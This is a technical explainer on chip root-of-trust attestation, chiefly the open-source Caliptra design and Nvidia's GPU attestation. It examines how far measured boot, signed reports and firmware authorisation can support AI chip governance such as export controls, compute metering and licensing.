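# What Root-of-Trust Attestation Provides and What AI Chip Governance Needs

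## AI chip governance and roots of trust: the background

AI chip governance means using the processors that train and run AI models to check or enforce rules about AI. These processors are AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100 and other datacenter GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs (tensor processing units), and their competitors. Many datacenter chips also carry a small security block, called a root of trust, which records the low-level software that the chip started with and signs reports about it. Cloud companies wanted this block for their own protection. Proposals for governing AI would have chips also prove their location, count their work, stop when a permit expires, and block their own use in a large cluster. A root of trust seems a natural place for these functions because it already holds a secret key. Whether it can perform them depends on its design. Outsiders can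 check this for Caliptra, one such design, because it is open source.

### Why governments look to the chip

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set out the usual case for governing AI through chips in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which draws on an August 2024 workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers. A chip is a physical object, and whoever holds it can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them around the world. The supply chain also depends on a few companies. TSMC makes the chips, Nvidia designs most of them, and ASML and a handful of others build the manufacturing equipment. High-end datacenter AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them would leave nearly all other electronics unaffected.

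Export controls are the most immediate motive for AI chip governance. The United States and its allies have restricted sales of advanced accelerators, and O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence from 2023 of large-scale diversion to the controlled countries, including smuggling through third countries. An export office sees the paperwork at the time of sale but little afterwards. A location check would let an honest buyer show that the chips are still where they should be, and members of the US Congress proposed one in the Chip Security Act.

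Domestic rules on AI development raise the problem of measuring training compute. Executive Order 14110 required American developers to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the EU's AI Act also uses a compute threshold. Under such rules, the developer calculates the compute it used, and the regulator has no way to measure it independently.

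Treaties are harder still, because a state that agrees to hold back its AI development wants evidence that the other side is doing the same, and the other side has a strong incentive to forge it. O'Gara and colleagues argue that without such evidence, each party suspects the others of cheating and races ahead. They also hope that trustworthy chips could reduce the need for export controls, though they concede that a government would need extremely high confidence before rolling any back.

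In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but gave government agencies a built-in way to listen. Concerns about privacy and technical weaknesses kept it from being widely adopted. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) warn that hardware for monitoring large AI developers could also be used to surveil people who use their chips for legitimate purposes. They list verifying chip location, verifying workloads, restricting usage and making hardware tamper-resistant as open problems, and they call many of the tools in their catalogue hypothetical and speculative.

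### What a governed chip would do

Usage metering, which O'Gara and colleagues call compute accounting, is a trustworthy count of how much computation a chip has done. Circuits on the chip count a proxy for that work, such as clock cycles, arithmetic operations or bytes moved to memory, and a security module signs the total with a key unique to that chip. Accelerators already have performance counters, which engineers use for debugging, but the user can reset them. A regulator's meter would have to run where the user can't tamper with it and keep its total when the power goes off.

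Location verification gives someone other than a chip's owner evidence of where the chip is. In the main scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, servers in known places send the chip a challenge over the internet, time its signed reply and convert the delay into a distance. Combining the distances from several servers narrows the chip's location to a region.

Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid permit, a small signed file that it can check without a network connection. O'Gara and colleagues describe a permit that allows a set amount of computation. Once the chip has used that up, it slows down or stops until its operator obtains the next permit. A licensing scheme therefore needs both a meter and a circuit that can throttle the chip. Intel has sold similar licences, under the name Intel On Demand, that unlock functions of its processors.

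An enforced limit is a cap that the hardware imposes on speed, workload or interconnect (the fast links through which accelerators exchange data). O'Gara and colleagues concentrate on interconnect because training a frontier model with current methods takes a large number of closely linked chips. One of their designs is a fixed set, in which chips have high bandwidth only within a pod of pre-authorised partners. The other is an adjustable cap, in which each chip authenticates the chips it communicates with and limits their number, and only a trusted party can raise the limit.

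Metering and location checks produce reports that somebody must then act on, with a letter, a fine or a refused export. A licence or a cap takes effect automatically, so a fault in it also halts a customer's work. O'Gara and colleagues see one advantage in this second approach, which is that a chip that enforces a rule locally need not send a regulator data about its user.

### The cryptographic vocabulary

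All of these schemes rest on the same few components.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file, computed by a hash function H that turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length, for instance 384 bits. Changing a single bit of the input gives an unrelated hash, and for a sound function nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. Comparing the hashes of two files is therefore enough, in practice, to tell whether the files are identical.

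A *digital signature* uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key and publishes the public key. To sign a message *m*, the signer computes *s* = Sign(private key, H(*m*)), where H is a hash function. Anyone with the public key can run Verify(public key, H(*m*), *s*), which succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. If a chip's owner can copy the private key out of the chip, another machine can produce the chip's signatures, and every guarantee that depends on the key fails.

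A valid signature shows where a message came from and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the message is true. O'Gara and colleagues make this point about security modules in general, noting that correct processing will not fix corrupt input. For example, a meter that undercounts will produce validly signed undercounts even if its signing key is secure.

A *certificate* is a signed statement, typically from the manufacturer, that a public key belongs to a particular device. A second certificate can authenticate the manufacturer's key, and so on up a chain to a key the reader already trusts. A regulator could keep a registry of chips' public keys and match each signed report against a record of who owns the chip.

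*Firmware* is the low-level code that a chip loads at start-up and that controls its hardware. Manufacturers update it on deployed chips, for example to fix faults, and an attacker who can replace it controls much of the chip. A *fuse* is a bit of storage that can change only once, from unburned to burned. Chips use fuses for values that must survive power loss and resist rewriting, such as the seed of a device's secret, the keys that authenticate its firmware, and the oldest firmware version it will still accept.

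### Roots of trust, and where Caliptra came from

When a computer starts, each layer of software loads the next and can check it before handing over control. This chain of checks has to start with a component that nothing else checks, called the root of trust. It is usually a small processor with code fixed in the silicon. If it doesn't work correctly, none of the later checks can be relied on.

Before 2022, the big server companies mostly put the root of trust on a separate chip on the motherboard. Google used Titan, and Microsoft used Cerberus, which it contributed in 2017 to the Open Compute Project, an industry group for open datacenter hardware. Someone with physical access can defeat the separate chip's firmware check by inserting a device (an interposer) into the slow link between the chip and the memory that holds the firmware. A root of trust inside the processor itself is much harder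 to attack.

Confidential computing added to this pressure. It runs a customer's work in a part of the machine that even the cloud operator cannot read. According to Open Compute Project's *Cloud security integrating trust into every chip*, it requires each individual chip to prove that it is trustworthy. But a server holds chips from several suppliers, each with its own security design, and the cloud operators had no common arrangement either. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, written soon after the launch, gives a plausible account in which Microsoft and Google each wanted a different root of trust in their suppliers' chips, and AMD, which had requests from both, tried to bring its customers together.

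The result was Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced jointly at the Open Compute Project's summit in October 2022. In Microsoft's announcement, *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security*, Russinovich presented it as a reusable block for CPUs, GPUs and accelerators, with both the circuit design and the firmware open to inspection. The CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware group under the Linux Foundation, now hosts the source code. According to *Caliptra*, the CHIPS Alliance's 2025 slides, the four founding companies make up the project's technical committee and decide major questions by a three-quarters vote. Version 1.0 dates from February 2024 and version 2.0 from April 2025. CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced the circuit design for version 2.1 that October, and version 2.2 is on the programme of the Open Compute Project's October 2026 summit.

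Caliptra is designed to be small and has few functions. Kelly (2025), in *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, puts version 2.0 and its surrounding subsystem at about 1.64 million logic gates, a tiny part of a GPU with tens of billions of transistors. Under the specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the core stores measurements (hashes of the code and configuration that the chip boots) and reports them signed with a key unique to the device. In passive mode, the SoC, the whole chip that contains Caliptra, boots itself and sends Caliptra its measurements. In subsystem mode, new in version 2.0, Caliptra also authorises the SoC's firmware before it can run.

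Caliptra's small size helps governance because a small block is easier to audit, but it is also an obstacle because its designers meant it to stay small. Bryan Kelly of Microsoft told SemiAnalysis in 2022 that good security technologies tend to go bad when management finds other useful things to put inside the secure boundary. "We want to keep Caliptra very clean and lean," he said. A usage meter or a licence checker is the sort of addition he wanted to keep out, even if he was not thinking of regulators.

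### Which accelerators contain it

Vendors have said surprisingly little about their use of Caliptra, though Google has said more than most. Its *Titanium hardware security architecture* (2024) describes Caliptra as part of the company's infrastructure and says that it helps build trust in the firmware of chips "such as CPUs, GPUs, and TPUs", but names no product or mode. In slides on its Ironwood TPU, Google (2025) lists an integrated root of trust without saying whose design it is. It is reasonable to guess that the design is Caliptra, but the slides don't confirm it.

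Kelly includes Caliptra in Microsoft Azure's security architecture and, in the same slides, announces a security chip in all new Azure servers in 2025. That chip is the Azure Integrated HSM, which is separate from Caliptra and guards customers' keys.

Nvidia's H100 does not use Caliptra, which consisted of draft specifications when the chip launched in 2022. The H100 must have Nvidia's own root of trust, because Azure offers it for confidential computing, which needs a root of trust in hardware. Later Nvidia GPUs could use Caliptra, but Nvidia's seat on the committee does not show that they do. A company might join to influence a standard, or because customers want Caliptra in its network cards. SemiAnalysis forecast that Microsoft and Google would demand Caliptra in all the compute, networking and storage-controller chips they buy. CHIPS Alliance (2026) lists speakers from AMD, Google, Intel,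 Marvell, Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung on Caliptra-related topics for this year's summit, which is good evidence of interest but does not show that any particular accelerator uses Caliptra.

Findings about Caliptra therefore describe a published design, and they apply to a proprietary root of trust only to the extent that its vendor has built something similar.

### Protecting the owner and binding the owner

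Google names the attackers that its hardware must withstand: a rogue employee or contractor with physical access to the machines, a rogue insider with login rights, and an outsider who has broken in over the network. Google itself is not on the list, because a company that buys a root of trust wants to know when somebody has tampered with its chips. If a report shows the wrong firmware, the company takes the machine out of service.

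Under a governance scheme, "the users themselves could be attackers", as O'Gara and colleagues write. The owner of a smuggled accelerator does not want its location reported accurately, and he can work on the chip unobserved for as long as he likes. Caliptra's threat model leaves out attacks that open the chip's package. That is defensible when guards and cameras surround the machine, but much less so when its owner may be the attacker. Governance also involves a regulator, whereas CHIPS Alliance designed firmware approval around two other parties: the manufacturer, who vouches that the code is genuine, and the owner, who decides which updates to accept.

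Four questions bring out what any proposed function would need.

1. What must be observed? A hash of the firmware is available at start-up. A count of arithmetic operations exists only while the chip is working, and in a different part of it.
2. Who decides? It may be a remote server, a regulator who issues permits, or logic on the chip that applies a fixed rule.
3. Which control point acts on the decision? A control point is a place in the chip where a signal can stop, slow or refuse work. Some act only at start-up. Others sit in the data path, the circuits that carry the workload itself.
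4. Against whom must it hold? O'Gara and colleagues borrow a scale from earlier work by Aarne and others. At the bottom are attackers who spend little and dread discovery. In the middle are attackers who will spend heavily but still hope to stay hidden. At the top are those who spend heavily and do not care who knows.

In ordinary cloud attestation, the firmware's hash is measured and the operator's own server judges the result. The operator then keeps suspect machines away from customers. The adversary is an insider who fears losing their job. A licence on an exported accelerator would instead require the chip to measure how much work it has done since its last permit. A foreign authority would decide whether to issue another, and if it didn't, a mechanism near the compute cores would have to throttle them. All of this must hold against the chip's owner, which may be a state.

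## Measured boot, device identity and signed attestation

An attestation is a signed report of a chip's identity and the firmware it started with. The chip produces it when a remote party, the verifier, sends a challenge. Caliptra gathers this information while the chip is starting up, so the start-up sequence determines what a verifier can learn later. The simpler case is passive mode, in which the SoC boots itself. This is the only mode in version 1.x.

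### From reset to a running chip

When the power comes on, reset logic starts two small processors, one running the SoC's boot ROM and the other running Caliptra's. A boot ROM is code that the manufacturer fixes in the silicon, so nobody can update it. Caliptra's ROM tests its cryptographic circuits against known answers, derives its first keys, and signals that it is ready for firmware. The SoC's ROM waits for that signal and then fetches the first piece of firmware.

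In CHIPS Alliance's main specification, Caliptra hashes its own firmware, while the SoC hashes the rest and sends the results to Caliptra. The SoC places Caliptra's firmware in the mailbox, a 128 KiB buffer the two use to exchange commands and data. Caliptra's ROM then checks the signatures, hashes the code and starts it. For SoC firmware, the SoC's ROM computes the hash and sends it to Caliptra in a "stash measurement" command before running the code. Each stage of SoC firmware then fetches and authenticates the next stage, sends its hash to Caliptra and hands over control.

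Caliptra has to receive a program's hash before the program runs. Otherwise, a malicious program could send Caliptra the hash of a harmless program in place of its own.

Caliptra's ROM can hold eight of these measurements before Caliptra's own firmware is running. Under CHIPS Alliance's ROM specification, a ninth is a fatal error, and the main specification requires attestation to stay off until the next cold reset (a restart from power-off). This is drastic, but a verifier would have no way to tell that a report was missing a measurement. When the security consultancy NCC Group (2023) reviewed Caliptra, one of its aims was to ensure that measurements could not be silently dropped.

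### Registers that only accumulate

Caliptra keeps measurements in 32 registers of 384 bits each, called platform configuration registers. The name comes from the TPM, the separate security chip found in many PCs. All of them hold zero after a cold reset. To record a measurement, Caliptra extends a register instead of overwriting it:

R<sub>new</sub> = H(R<sub>old</sub> ‖ *m*)

Here *m* is the new measurement, H is the hash function SHA-384, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. If a chip records measurement *a* and then measurement *b*, the register goes from 0 to H(0 ‖ *a*) and then to H(H(0 ‖ *a*) ‖ *b*). Recording *b* first would give an unrelated value. An attacker who wants to hide *b* would have to find a further input that returns the register to H(0 ‖ *a*), which a sound hash function makes impractical.

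Two pairs of registers cover Caliptra's own firmware. In each pair, one register describes the code now running, and Caliptra resets and refills it at every update. The other accumulates measurements until the next cold reset. Register 31 accumulates the measurements that the SoC stashes. Software elsewhere on the chip can request that Caliptra extend registers 4 to 30 with any value the software supplies.

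### A key for each layer of firmware

Caliptra uses DICE, a method from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body. Under DICE, the chip derives a chain of keys at each cold boot, partly from measurements of its firmware. If the chip instead signed its reports with one permanent key, any firmware that obtained the key could sign any report for the rest of the chip's life.

The tool for this is a key derivation function, written here as KDF(*s*, *x*), which turns a secret *s* and another input *x* into a new secret. Nobody can recover *s* from the new secret, or predict the new secret without knowing *s*.

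The chain begins with a 512-bit seed, which the manufacturer burns into the chip's fuses in scrambled form. At cold boot, the hardware unscrambles the seed into the unique device secret and stores it in a key vault, a memory whose contents the cryptographic circuits can use but software cannot read. The derivation then runs as follows, with some fixed labels left out.

| Secret | Key pair made from it | Signer of the key's certificate |
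|---|---|---|
| C<sub>1</sub> = KDF(unique device secret) | IDevID | the manufacturer |
| C<sub>2</sub> = KDF(C<sub>1</sub>, owner's random bits) | LDevID | IDevID key |
| C<sub>3</sub> = KDF(C<sub>2</sub>, register 0) | first firmware alias | LDevID key |
| C<sub>4</sub> = KDF(C<sub>3</sub>, hash of the runtime firmware) | runtime alias | first firmware alias key |
| C<sub>5</sub> = KDF(C<sub>4</sub>, recorded measurements) | leaf | runtime alias key |

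IDevID is the chip's initial device identity. The manufacturer certifies it in the factory, and it never changes. LDevID, the local identity, also depends on up to 256 random bits that the owner can burn into fuses after delivery. The LDevID protects an owner against someone who copied the chip's secret in the supply chain, because that person doesn't have the owner's bits. The chip has two slots for those bits, so an owner can change its LDevID at most twice. IDevIDs are the better choice for a regulator's registry of chips, because owners can't change them.

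Caliptra's own firmware consists of a small first stage, which CHIPS Alliance calls the first mutable code, and the runtime firmware, which handles requests once the chip is up. Each gets its own alias key. Caliptra makes two versions of the device and alias keys, one using conventional elliptic-curve cryptography and one using ML-DSA, a newer scheme meant to resist attacks by quantum computers.

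If the manufacturer finds a vulnerability in the first stage and issues a corrected version, the new code has a different hash, so register 0 holds a different value. That changes C<sub>3</sub>, the alias key and every key below it. An attacker who used the vulnerability to steal the old C<sub>3</sub> can still sign with the old alias key, but that key's certificate contains the hash of the faulty code, so a verifier can reject it. The attacker can't compute the new C<sub>3</sub> without C<sub>2</sub>, which the ROM overwrote before the faulty code began to run. The ROM also erases the private IDevID and LDevID keys as soon as each has signed the next certificate. Manufacturers can therefore recover from bad firmware without replacing the chip, which CHIPS Alliance calls renewable security.

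The ROM also uses register 0 to record the chip's lifecycle state, whether debugging is on, the firmware's security version, and the public keys of the manufacturer and the owner. Because the debug setting is recorded, turning on debug access would by itself change the alias key. In a debug state, Caliptra's hardware also replaces the unique device secret with a publicly known test value and clears the key vault. The chip can still produce signatures, but they should no longer lead back to the manufacturer's certificate. NCC Group aimed to check this in its review. The protection works only if the SoC's designers make the SoC's own debug modes put Caliptra into its debug state too.

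### Recording code and refusing code

Measured boot records each piece of firmware before it runs, whether or not it is approved. Verified boot refuses to run firmware that lacks a valid signature. In passive mode, Caliptra verifies its own firmware but only measures the SoC's.

The root of trust checks its own firmware before starting it. The ROM hashes the manufacturer's list of signing keys, compares the result with a value in fuses, and confirms that the key in use has not been revoked. It also checks the manufacturer's and the owner's signatures on the firmware's header. The header contains the hash of a table of contents, which contains the hashes of the two code images, so these signatures protect the whole bundle. Finally, the ROM checks that the firmware's security version is at least the minimum set in the fuses. If any step fails, the new firmware does not start.

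In passive mode, Caliptra does not verify the SoC's firmware. An accelerator with malicious firmware can boot normally, and Caliptra will then sign an accurate report containing that firmware's hash. Most SoCs verify their own firmware, but they rely on their boot code to do so, and its quality varies by vendor.

Caliptra can check a signature for the SoC. It can also take a signed list of up to 127 approved hashes from the SoC and report whether a given image is on the list. But under CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v2.0.1*, the SoC doesn't have to supply the list or act on the result. The specification describes Caliptra 1.x as "not capable of providing any enforcement of measurements" for SoC firmware. Only the subsystem mode of version 2.x adds a GO bit that can hold an image back.

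Passive mode alone therefore could not enforce a rule such as "this accelerator may run only firmware with a working usage meter". It would let an inspector find out that an accelerator had broken the rule, if the inspector could query it.

### The attestation exchange

The verifier starts by sending a nonce, a random number it has never used before. Caliptra has no network connection, so software on the machine carries the nonce in and the reply out. That software can lose or delay a message, but if it alters one, the signature check fails.

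In the simplest reply, Caliptra hashes the values of all 32 registers together with the 32-byte nonce and signs the result with the first firmware alias key. It returns the register values, a reset counter for each, the nonce and the signature. In another form of reply, the leaf key signs the nonce, and the verifier reads the measurements from the leaf key's certificate. This second form suits SPDM, an industry protocol that devices in a server use to authenticate one another.

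To check the reply, the verifier follows the certificates from a manufacturer's key that it already trusts down to the key that signed the reply. It also checks that the hashes in the alias certificates match versions of Caliptra's firmware that it considers good, and that the signed nonce equals the one it sent. Without the nonce, a machine's owner could record one good report, install different firmware, and replay the old report for years.

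The cumulative registers are harder to read because a hash can't be reversed to recover the measurements that went into it, so the machine also sends an event log that lists each measurement in order. The verifier starts from zero, applies the extend formula to every entry, and compares the result with the signed register. If they match, the log is complete and in the right order. The log needs no protection because an edited version won't reproduce the register. Caliptra's built-in log, which a reset wipes, covers only the entries that Caliptra makes by itself during boot, so the SoC's software has to log the rest.

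Parts of an SoC can also restart while the rest keeps running. Caliptra keeps a restart counter for each such component and extends the component's cumulative measurement at every restart. CHIPS Alliance gives the example of a component that boots firmware A, restarts once, takes an update to firmware B, and restarts twice more. The log has two entries, A at count 0 and B at count 2, and the counter is at 4. From the log and the counter, the verifier can infer that the component booted A, A, B, B, B, and compute the expected measurement.

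The last step is to compare the measurements with known-good values, which is harder institutionally than cryptographically. A hash identifies a program but doesn't show what it does, so somebody has to examine the firmware releases for every accelerator model and publish the hashes of the approved ones. Anyone can examine Caliptra's firmware, since its source is public, but a regulator would need the vendor's cooperation to examine the SoC's firmware, which would contain any meter or speed limit.

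### Proving that a faulty version has not run

Caliptra can update its own firmware without restarting the machine, and CHIPS Alliance gives an example of the problem this creates. Versions A and C are presumed good, but version B has a known security hole. One chip updates directly from A to C, while another goes from A to B to C. Both now run C, but an attacker may have used the hole in B to leave something behind on the second chip.

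Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the hashes of the three versions. (The real registers also take in a hash of each version's manifest, which changes nothing in the argument.) The register for the current firmware holds H(0 ‖ *c*) on both chips, so it can't tell them apart. The cumulative register can:

- A then C: H(H(0 ‖ *a*) ‖ *c*)
- A then B then C: H(H(H(0 ‖ *a*) ‖ *b*) ‖ *c*)

The verifier has to check the evidence in order, since each step relies on the one before. It first uses the LDevID certificate to confirm that the chip is genuine. The first alias certificate, which the ROM produced, then gives the hash of the first-stage firmware. If that firmware is good, the verifier can trust the runtime alias certificate, because the first stage measured the runtime firmware and signed the certificate. If the runtime alias certificate shows version A or C, the verifier can also trust the value of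 the cumulative register, because those versions read the register correctly. Replaying the log is worthwhile only after these checks. If the log reproduces the register and *b* does not appear in it, version B has not run since power-on. The nonce shows that the evidence describes the chip as it is now.

If B did run, an attacker could have used it to alter the SoC measurements that Caliptra keeps in ordinary memory. The attacker could not have removed *b* from the hardware register or changed what A or C would later report about that register. A verifier can therefore still detect that B ran, and one who does should discard the other measurements.

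The registers lose their contents when the power goes off, so a report covers only the period since power-on, which is a serious restriction for governance. An owner could run B all of last month, power the machine down, start it with C, and give a clean report. This is acceptable to a cloud operator, who needs to know whether the machine is safe to use today. But a regulator usually wants to know what a chip has been doing, and a session that begins and ends between two challenges leaves nothing in the registers. Fuses are a better remedy for the narrower problem of a known-bad version. Once someone has burned in a minimum version above B's, Caliptra refuses to start B, even with a valid signature, unless the vendor or owner has burned the fuse that disables this check.

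### How a valid signature can cover a false measurement

The stash command contains a 48-byte hash, a short label and some version information, but not the firmware. Caliptra therefore cannot hash the code itself to check the value the SoC sends. It records that value and later signs it.

In its threat model for Caliptra, CHIPS Alliance acknowledges the problem. The table of assets lists two ways to attack the boot measurements that Caliptra gathers. An attacker could alter a measurement on its way to Caliptra or have the SoC send a manipulated one. The table lists no mitigations for either attack.

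Suppose the first stage of SoC firmware is a genuine, signed release with a bug. The SoC's ROM measures this stage correctly, because ROM code can't be changed, but an attacker then uses the bug to take control of the stage. The hijacked stage loads an altered second stage and sends Caliptra the hash of the unaltered one. The verifier receives a valid certificate chain, a fresh nonce, and a log of approved hashes that reproduces the registers exactly, even though the altered firmware is running.

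Measured boot is still useful, because the attacker needs a flaw in an approved release or in the ROM before he can falsify anything, and a verifier can remove a release from its list as soon as the flaw becomes known. But a single such flaw anywhere in the chain gives him control of everything after it. He can also attack the firmware after it has loaded. The recorded hash will still be correct, because it describes the code as it was when it started.

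The same weakness affects any other fact recorded in the registers. Accelerator software could extend register 10 with the hash of a training program or a running total of arithmetic operations, and Caliptra would sign either without checking it. On a governed chip, that software may belong to the party under inspection.

### What a report can settle

If the unique device secret is still secret, the SoC's designers have connected Caliptra properly, and the report has passed every check, a verifier can draw the following conclusions.

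| Question | Answer from a valid report |
|---|---|
| Is this a genuine chip? | Yes. The signature leads back to a certificate from the manufacturer. |
| Which firmware did Caliptra itself start? | Known, from hashes that the ROM and first stage computed. |
| Which firmware did the SoC start? | Known only as far as the SoC's earlier stages measured it correctly. |
| Was debugging off? | Yes. With debugging on, the chip loses the keys it needs to sign. |
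| Is the report fresh? | Yes. It includes the verifier's nonce. |
| Where is the chip? | Unknown. The certificates and measurements are the same in any country. |
| Who has the chip? | Unknown. The report includes a firmware-signing key of the owner, which a thief or a buyer may leave in place. |
| What workload is it running? | Unknown, unless other software recorded it. |
| How much computation has it done? | Unknown. No circuit in Caliptra counts it. |

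The unknowns in the table arise because Caliptra is designed for the control plane, the part of a chip that configures and starts things. CHIPS Alliance describes everything Caliptra offers as "control plane services, useful to power on a system or start a task", and the specification does not require it to have any capability in the data path. Even its general cryptographic commands are not meant for high performance, because every request has to go through the mailbox.

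Caliptra's runtime firmware waits for a mailbox interrupt, reads the command, executes it, writes the reply and sleeps until the next interrupt. During a training run that lasts for weeks, Caliptra may be idle most of the time. It cannot observe the workload's operations or slow them. If Caliptra suffers a fatal error while the SoC is running normally, the specification does not require the SoC to handle it immediately, so even a crash need not disturb the workload.

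All this is sensible for a component that has to fit into storage drives and network cards as well as accelerators. But it means attestation supplies only some of the functions needed for governance proposals: a trustworthy identity and a good record of start-up. The rest must come from circuits that Caliptra doesn't include.

### Nvidia's datacenter GPUs

Nvidia's datacenter GPUs, beginning with the H100, support attestation that works in much the same way. Each GPU has a unique key, with a certificate chain that leads to Nvidia. A verifier sends a nonce, the GPU returns signed measurements of its firmware and configuration, and the verifier compares them with reference values that Nvidia publishes. Customers who rent a GPU for confidential computing can run the comparison themselves or send the evidence to an Nvidia service that does it.

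The important difference for a regulator is that outsiders can't examine Nvidia's circuit design as they can Caliptra's. Nvidia designs the root of trust, writes the firmware, certifies the keys and publishes the reference values. The exchange also leaves out the same information. A passing result shows the customer that a real H100 started with approved firmware in the expected configuration, but not where the GPU is or how much work it has done.

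### Acting on a report

Passive-mode attestation can't stop a chip, so any consequence has to come from outside the chip. A verifier can withhold something the machine's user needs.

Encryption keys are the clearest example of something that can be withheld from a machine that fails attestation. A company that rents accelerators can keep its model weights encrypted and have a key server challenge each machine. The server releases the key only if the machine returns a good report, and without the key the machine can't read the weights. The company can protect data in the same way. A cloud operator can refuse to schedule customers' jobs on a machine that fails, and a manufacturer could make support or software downloads depend on a good report.

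Sealing achieves something similar without a remote server. A separate device such as a TPM holds a secret and releases it only if Caliptra can sign with a particular leaf key. The leaf key depends on the recorded measurements, so a machine with different firmware has a different key and the TPM does not release the secret. Ordinary updates can also cause a mismatch. A chip updated from firmware A to B to C without restarting has one leaf key, but after a power cycle it starts directly with C and has another. Before a planned restart, the SoC must therefore have Caliptra predict the new key and then reseal the secret to match.

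All of these measures work only on someone who needs what the verifier holds, and the chip keeps running even if attestation fails. CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra even has a command to disable attestation, for cases where Caliptra's firmware won't load and the SoC has to continue booting. Caliptra then replaces its current secret with zeroes, so its signatures fail any verifier's check until the next cold reset, while the rest of the SoC continues to boot.

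That is enough for a cloud company, which decides where its work goes. But the owner of a smuggled accelerator may have his own training data, freely downloaded model weights, and a private network with no verifier. Caliptra produces a report only in response to a request, so on such a network it may never produce one. If a regulator sends a challenge, the owner can leave it unanswered, and the accelerator will keep training at full speed.

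## Firmware authorisation: how Caliptra 2.x can refuse to run code

In passive mode, Caliptra only records the firmware that the SoC starts. In subsystem mode, it can also prevent that firmware from starting. Under CHIPS Alliance's main specification, Caliptra in subsystem mode is the root of trust for the whole SoC and provides secure boot as well as attestation. The chip's designer chooses between the two modes.

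The subsystem surrounds the Caliptra core with several other blocks. A fuse controller manages the one-time storage, and a life-cycle controller tracks whether the chip is in manufacturing or in production. A serial interface receives firmware from outside. The manufacturer control unit (MCU), a small processor, runs the chip maker's platform firmware and does much of the start-up work that the SoC's boot code does in passive mode. A company that wants to use the Caliptra trademark for its subsystem must use all these blocks unchanged.

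### Starting up under a signed manifest

The SoC manifest is a signed list of approved hashes. An SoC in passive mode can ignore it, but in subsystem mode start-up cannot continue past the MCU without it.

1. At power-on, the MCU and Caliptra both start from code in ROM. Caliptra derives its identity keys and opens the serial interface.
2. A management controller on the server's motherboard sends Caliptra's own firmware in blocks of up to 256 bytes. Caliptra's ROM checks the signatures and starts it.
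3. The management controller sends the SoC manifest. Caliptra checks it with keys from its own firmware image and records its measurement.
4. The management controller sends the MCU's firmware. Caliptra writes it into a region of the MCU's memory that the MCU itself can't yet reach, and then hashes what is there.
5. Caliptra compares this hash with the one in the manifest. If they match, it sets the GO bit, a register bit that also drives a wire.
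6. The MCU starts its firmware, which fetches the images for the chip's other processors. It submits each one to Caliptra for the same comparison, and each has a GO bit of its own.

Under CHIPS Alliance's *Reference ROM Specification*, the MCU's boot code polls until Caliptra signals that the firmware is ready, then requests a hardware reset of the MCU. If the firmware check fails, Caliptra reports a fatal error to the management controller and the GO bit stays clear.

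Subsystem mode also improves the evidence. Caliptra hashes the copy of the MCU's firmware that will run, so nobody can supply a false hash.

The later images have weaker protection. The MCU streams each of them through Caliptra's hashing circuit, and in some designs it writes the image to its final destination at the same time. Caliptra checks only the data it receives, so a hijacked MCU could send it an approved image and write a different one to the destination, unless the chip's designer has prevented this. The attacker would first need a flaw in MCU firmware that Caliptra had approved, which makes this much harder than attacking an SoC that doesn't check its firmware.

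### Clearing and setting the bit during an update

Cloud operators don't like to restart machines, so the subsystem can replace firmware while the chip is running. When the MCU updates its own firmware, it can give Caliptra a new manifest; otherwise, Caliptra uses the latest one it has. The MCU places the new image in staging memory, where Caliptra reads and hashes it. If the image passes, Caliptra waits for a command to activate it.

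When the command arrives, Caliptra clears the GO bit, which drives the wire low. Reset logic interrupts the MCU, waits for its firmware to acknowledge that it is ready to stop, and then holds the MCU in reset. Caliptra copies the staged image into the MCU's memory and sets the GO bit again. This drives the wire high and releases the reset, and the MCU starts the new code. The published steps don't include a second hash after the copy, so the designer should make sure that nobody can alter the staging memory between the first hash and the copy.

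Caliptra first checks all the new images for the chip's other processors and compares each one's hash with that of the running version. It then sets the GO bits for the images that have changed, and the MCU and the SoC's own logic distribute them.

The specification has Caliptra withdraw permission from a running processor only during an update. This would make a poor off switch, because Caliptra clears the MCU's bit only after a replacement has passed its checks and someone has asked to activate it. The reset also waits for an acknowledgement from the firmware it is about to stop, which malicious firmware might never send. CHIPS Alliance wants these updates to finish without disturbing the customer's work, so it expects designers to buffer requests to the MCU while the bit is clear, and a training run should continue uninterrupted.

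### Where the guarantee ends

The standard subsystem enforces Caliptra's refusal to start the MCU's firmware, because the MCU cannot run code in memory it cannot reach. Outside the subsystem, CHIPS Alliance only offers recommendations, and any logic there is "SoC specific and will be custom to the SoC design".

An accelerator might have a small processor, the scheduler, that assigns work to the compute cores. When Caliptra approves an image for the scheduler, it sends the MCU a success message, changes a register bit and drives the GO wire high. The designer can connect that wire to a circuit that stops the scheduler from executing anything until the wire is high, so that software cannot start an unapproved image. Alternatively, the MCU's firmware can read the success message and release the scheduler itself, but then unapproved images are blocked only while that firmware works correctly.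 If the designer does neither, Caliptra's approval has no effect on whether the scheduler runs.

A remote verifier can't tell these designs apart, because an attestation report contains hashes of firmware but no information about the wiring. The trademark rules don't guarantee any particular wiring either, since they cover only the blocks inside the subsystem. A regulator who wanted to rely on GO bits would have to examine the circuit design of each accelerator model, or trust somebody who had.

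Large accelerators often consist of several chiplets (separate pieces of silicon in one package), which makes the examination harder. One security controller can serve all the chiplets. The MCU on the main chiplet fetches the others' firmware and streams it to them over an internal link, but the extra control signals this requires are again specific to the SoC.

### Signatures, version counters and debug access

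Caliptra's own firmware needs both the vendor's and the owner's signatures. The factory burns a hash of the vendor's keys into fuses, but fusing a hash of the owner's keys is optional. If the owner's fuses are blank, Caliptra takes the owner's public key from the firmware image and keeps it until the power goes off. Whoever holds such a chip can therefore act as its owner by signing the firmware with a new key, as long as the vendor has signed that firmware too.

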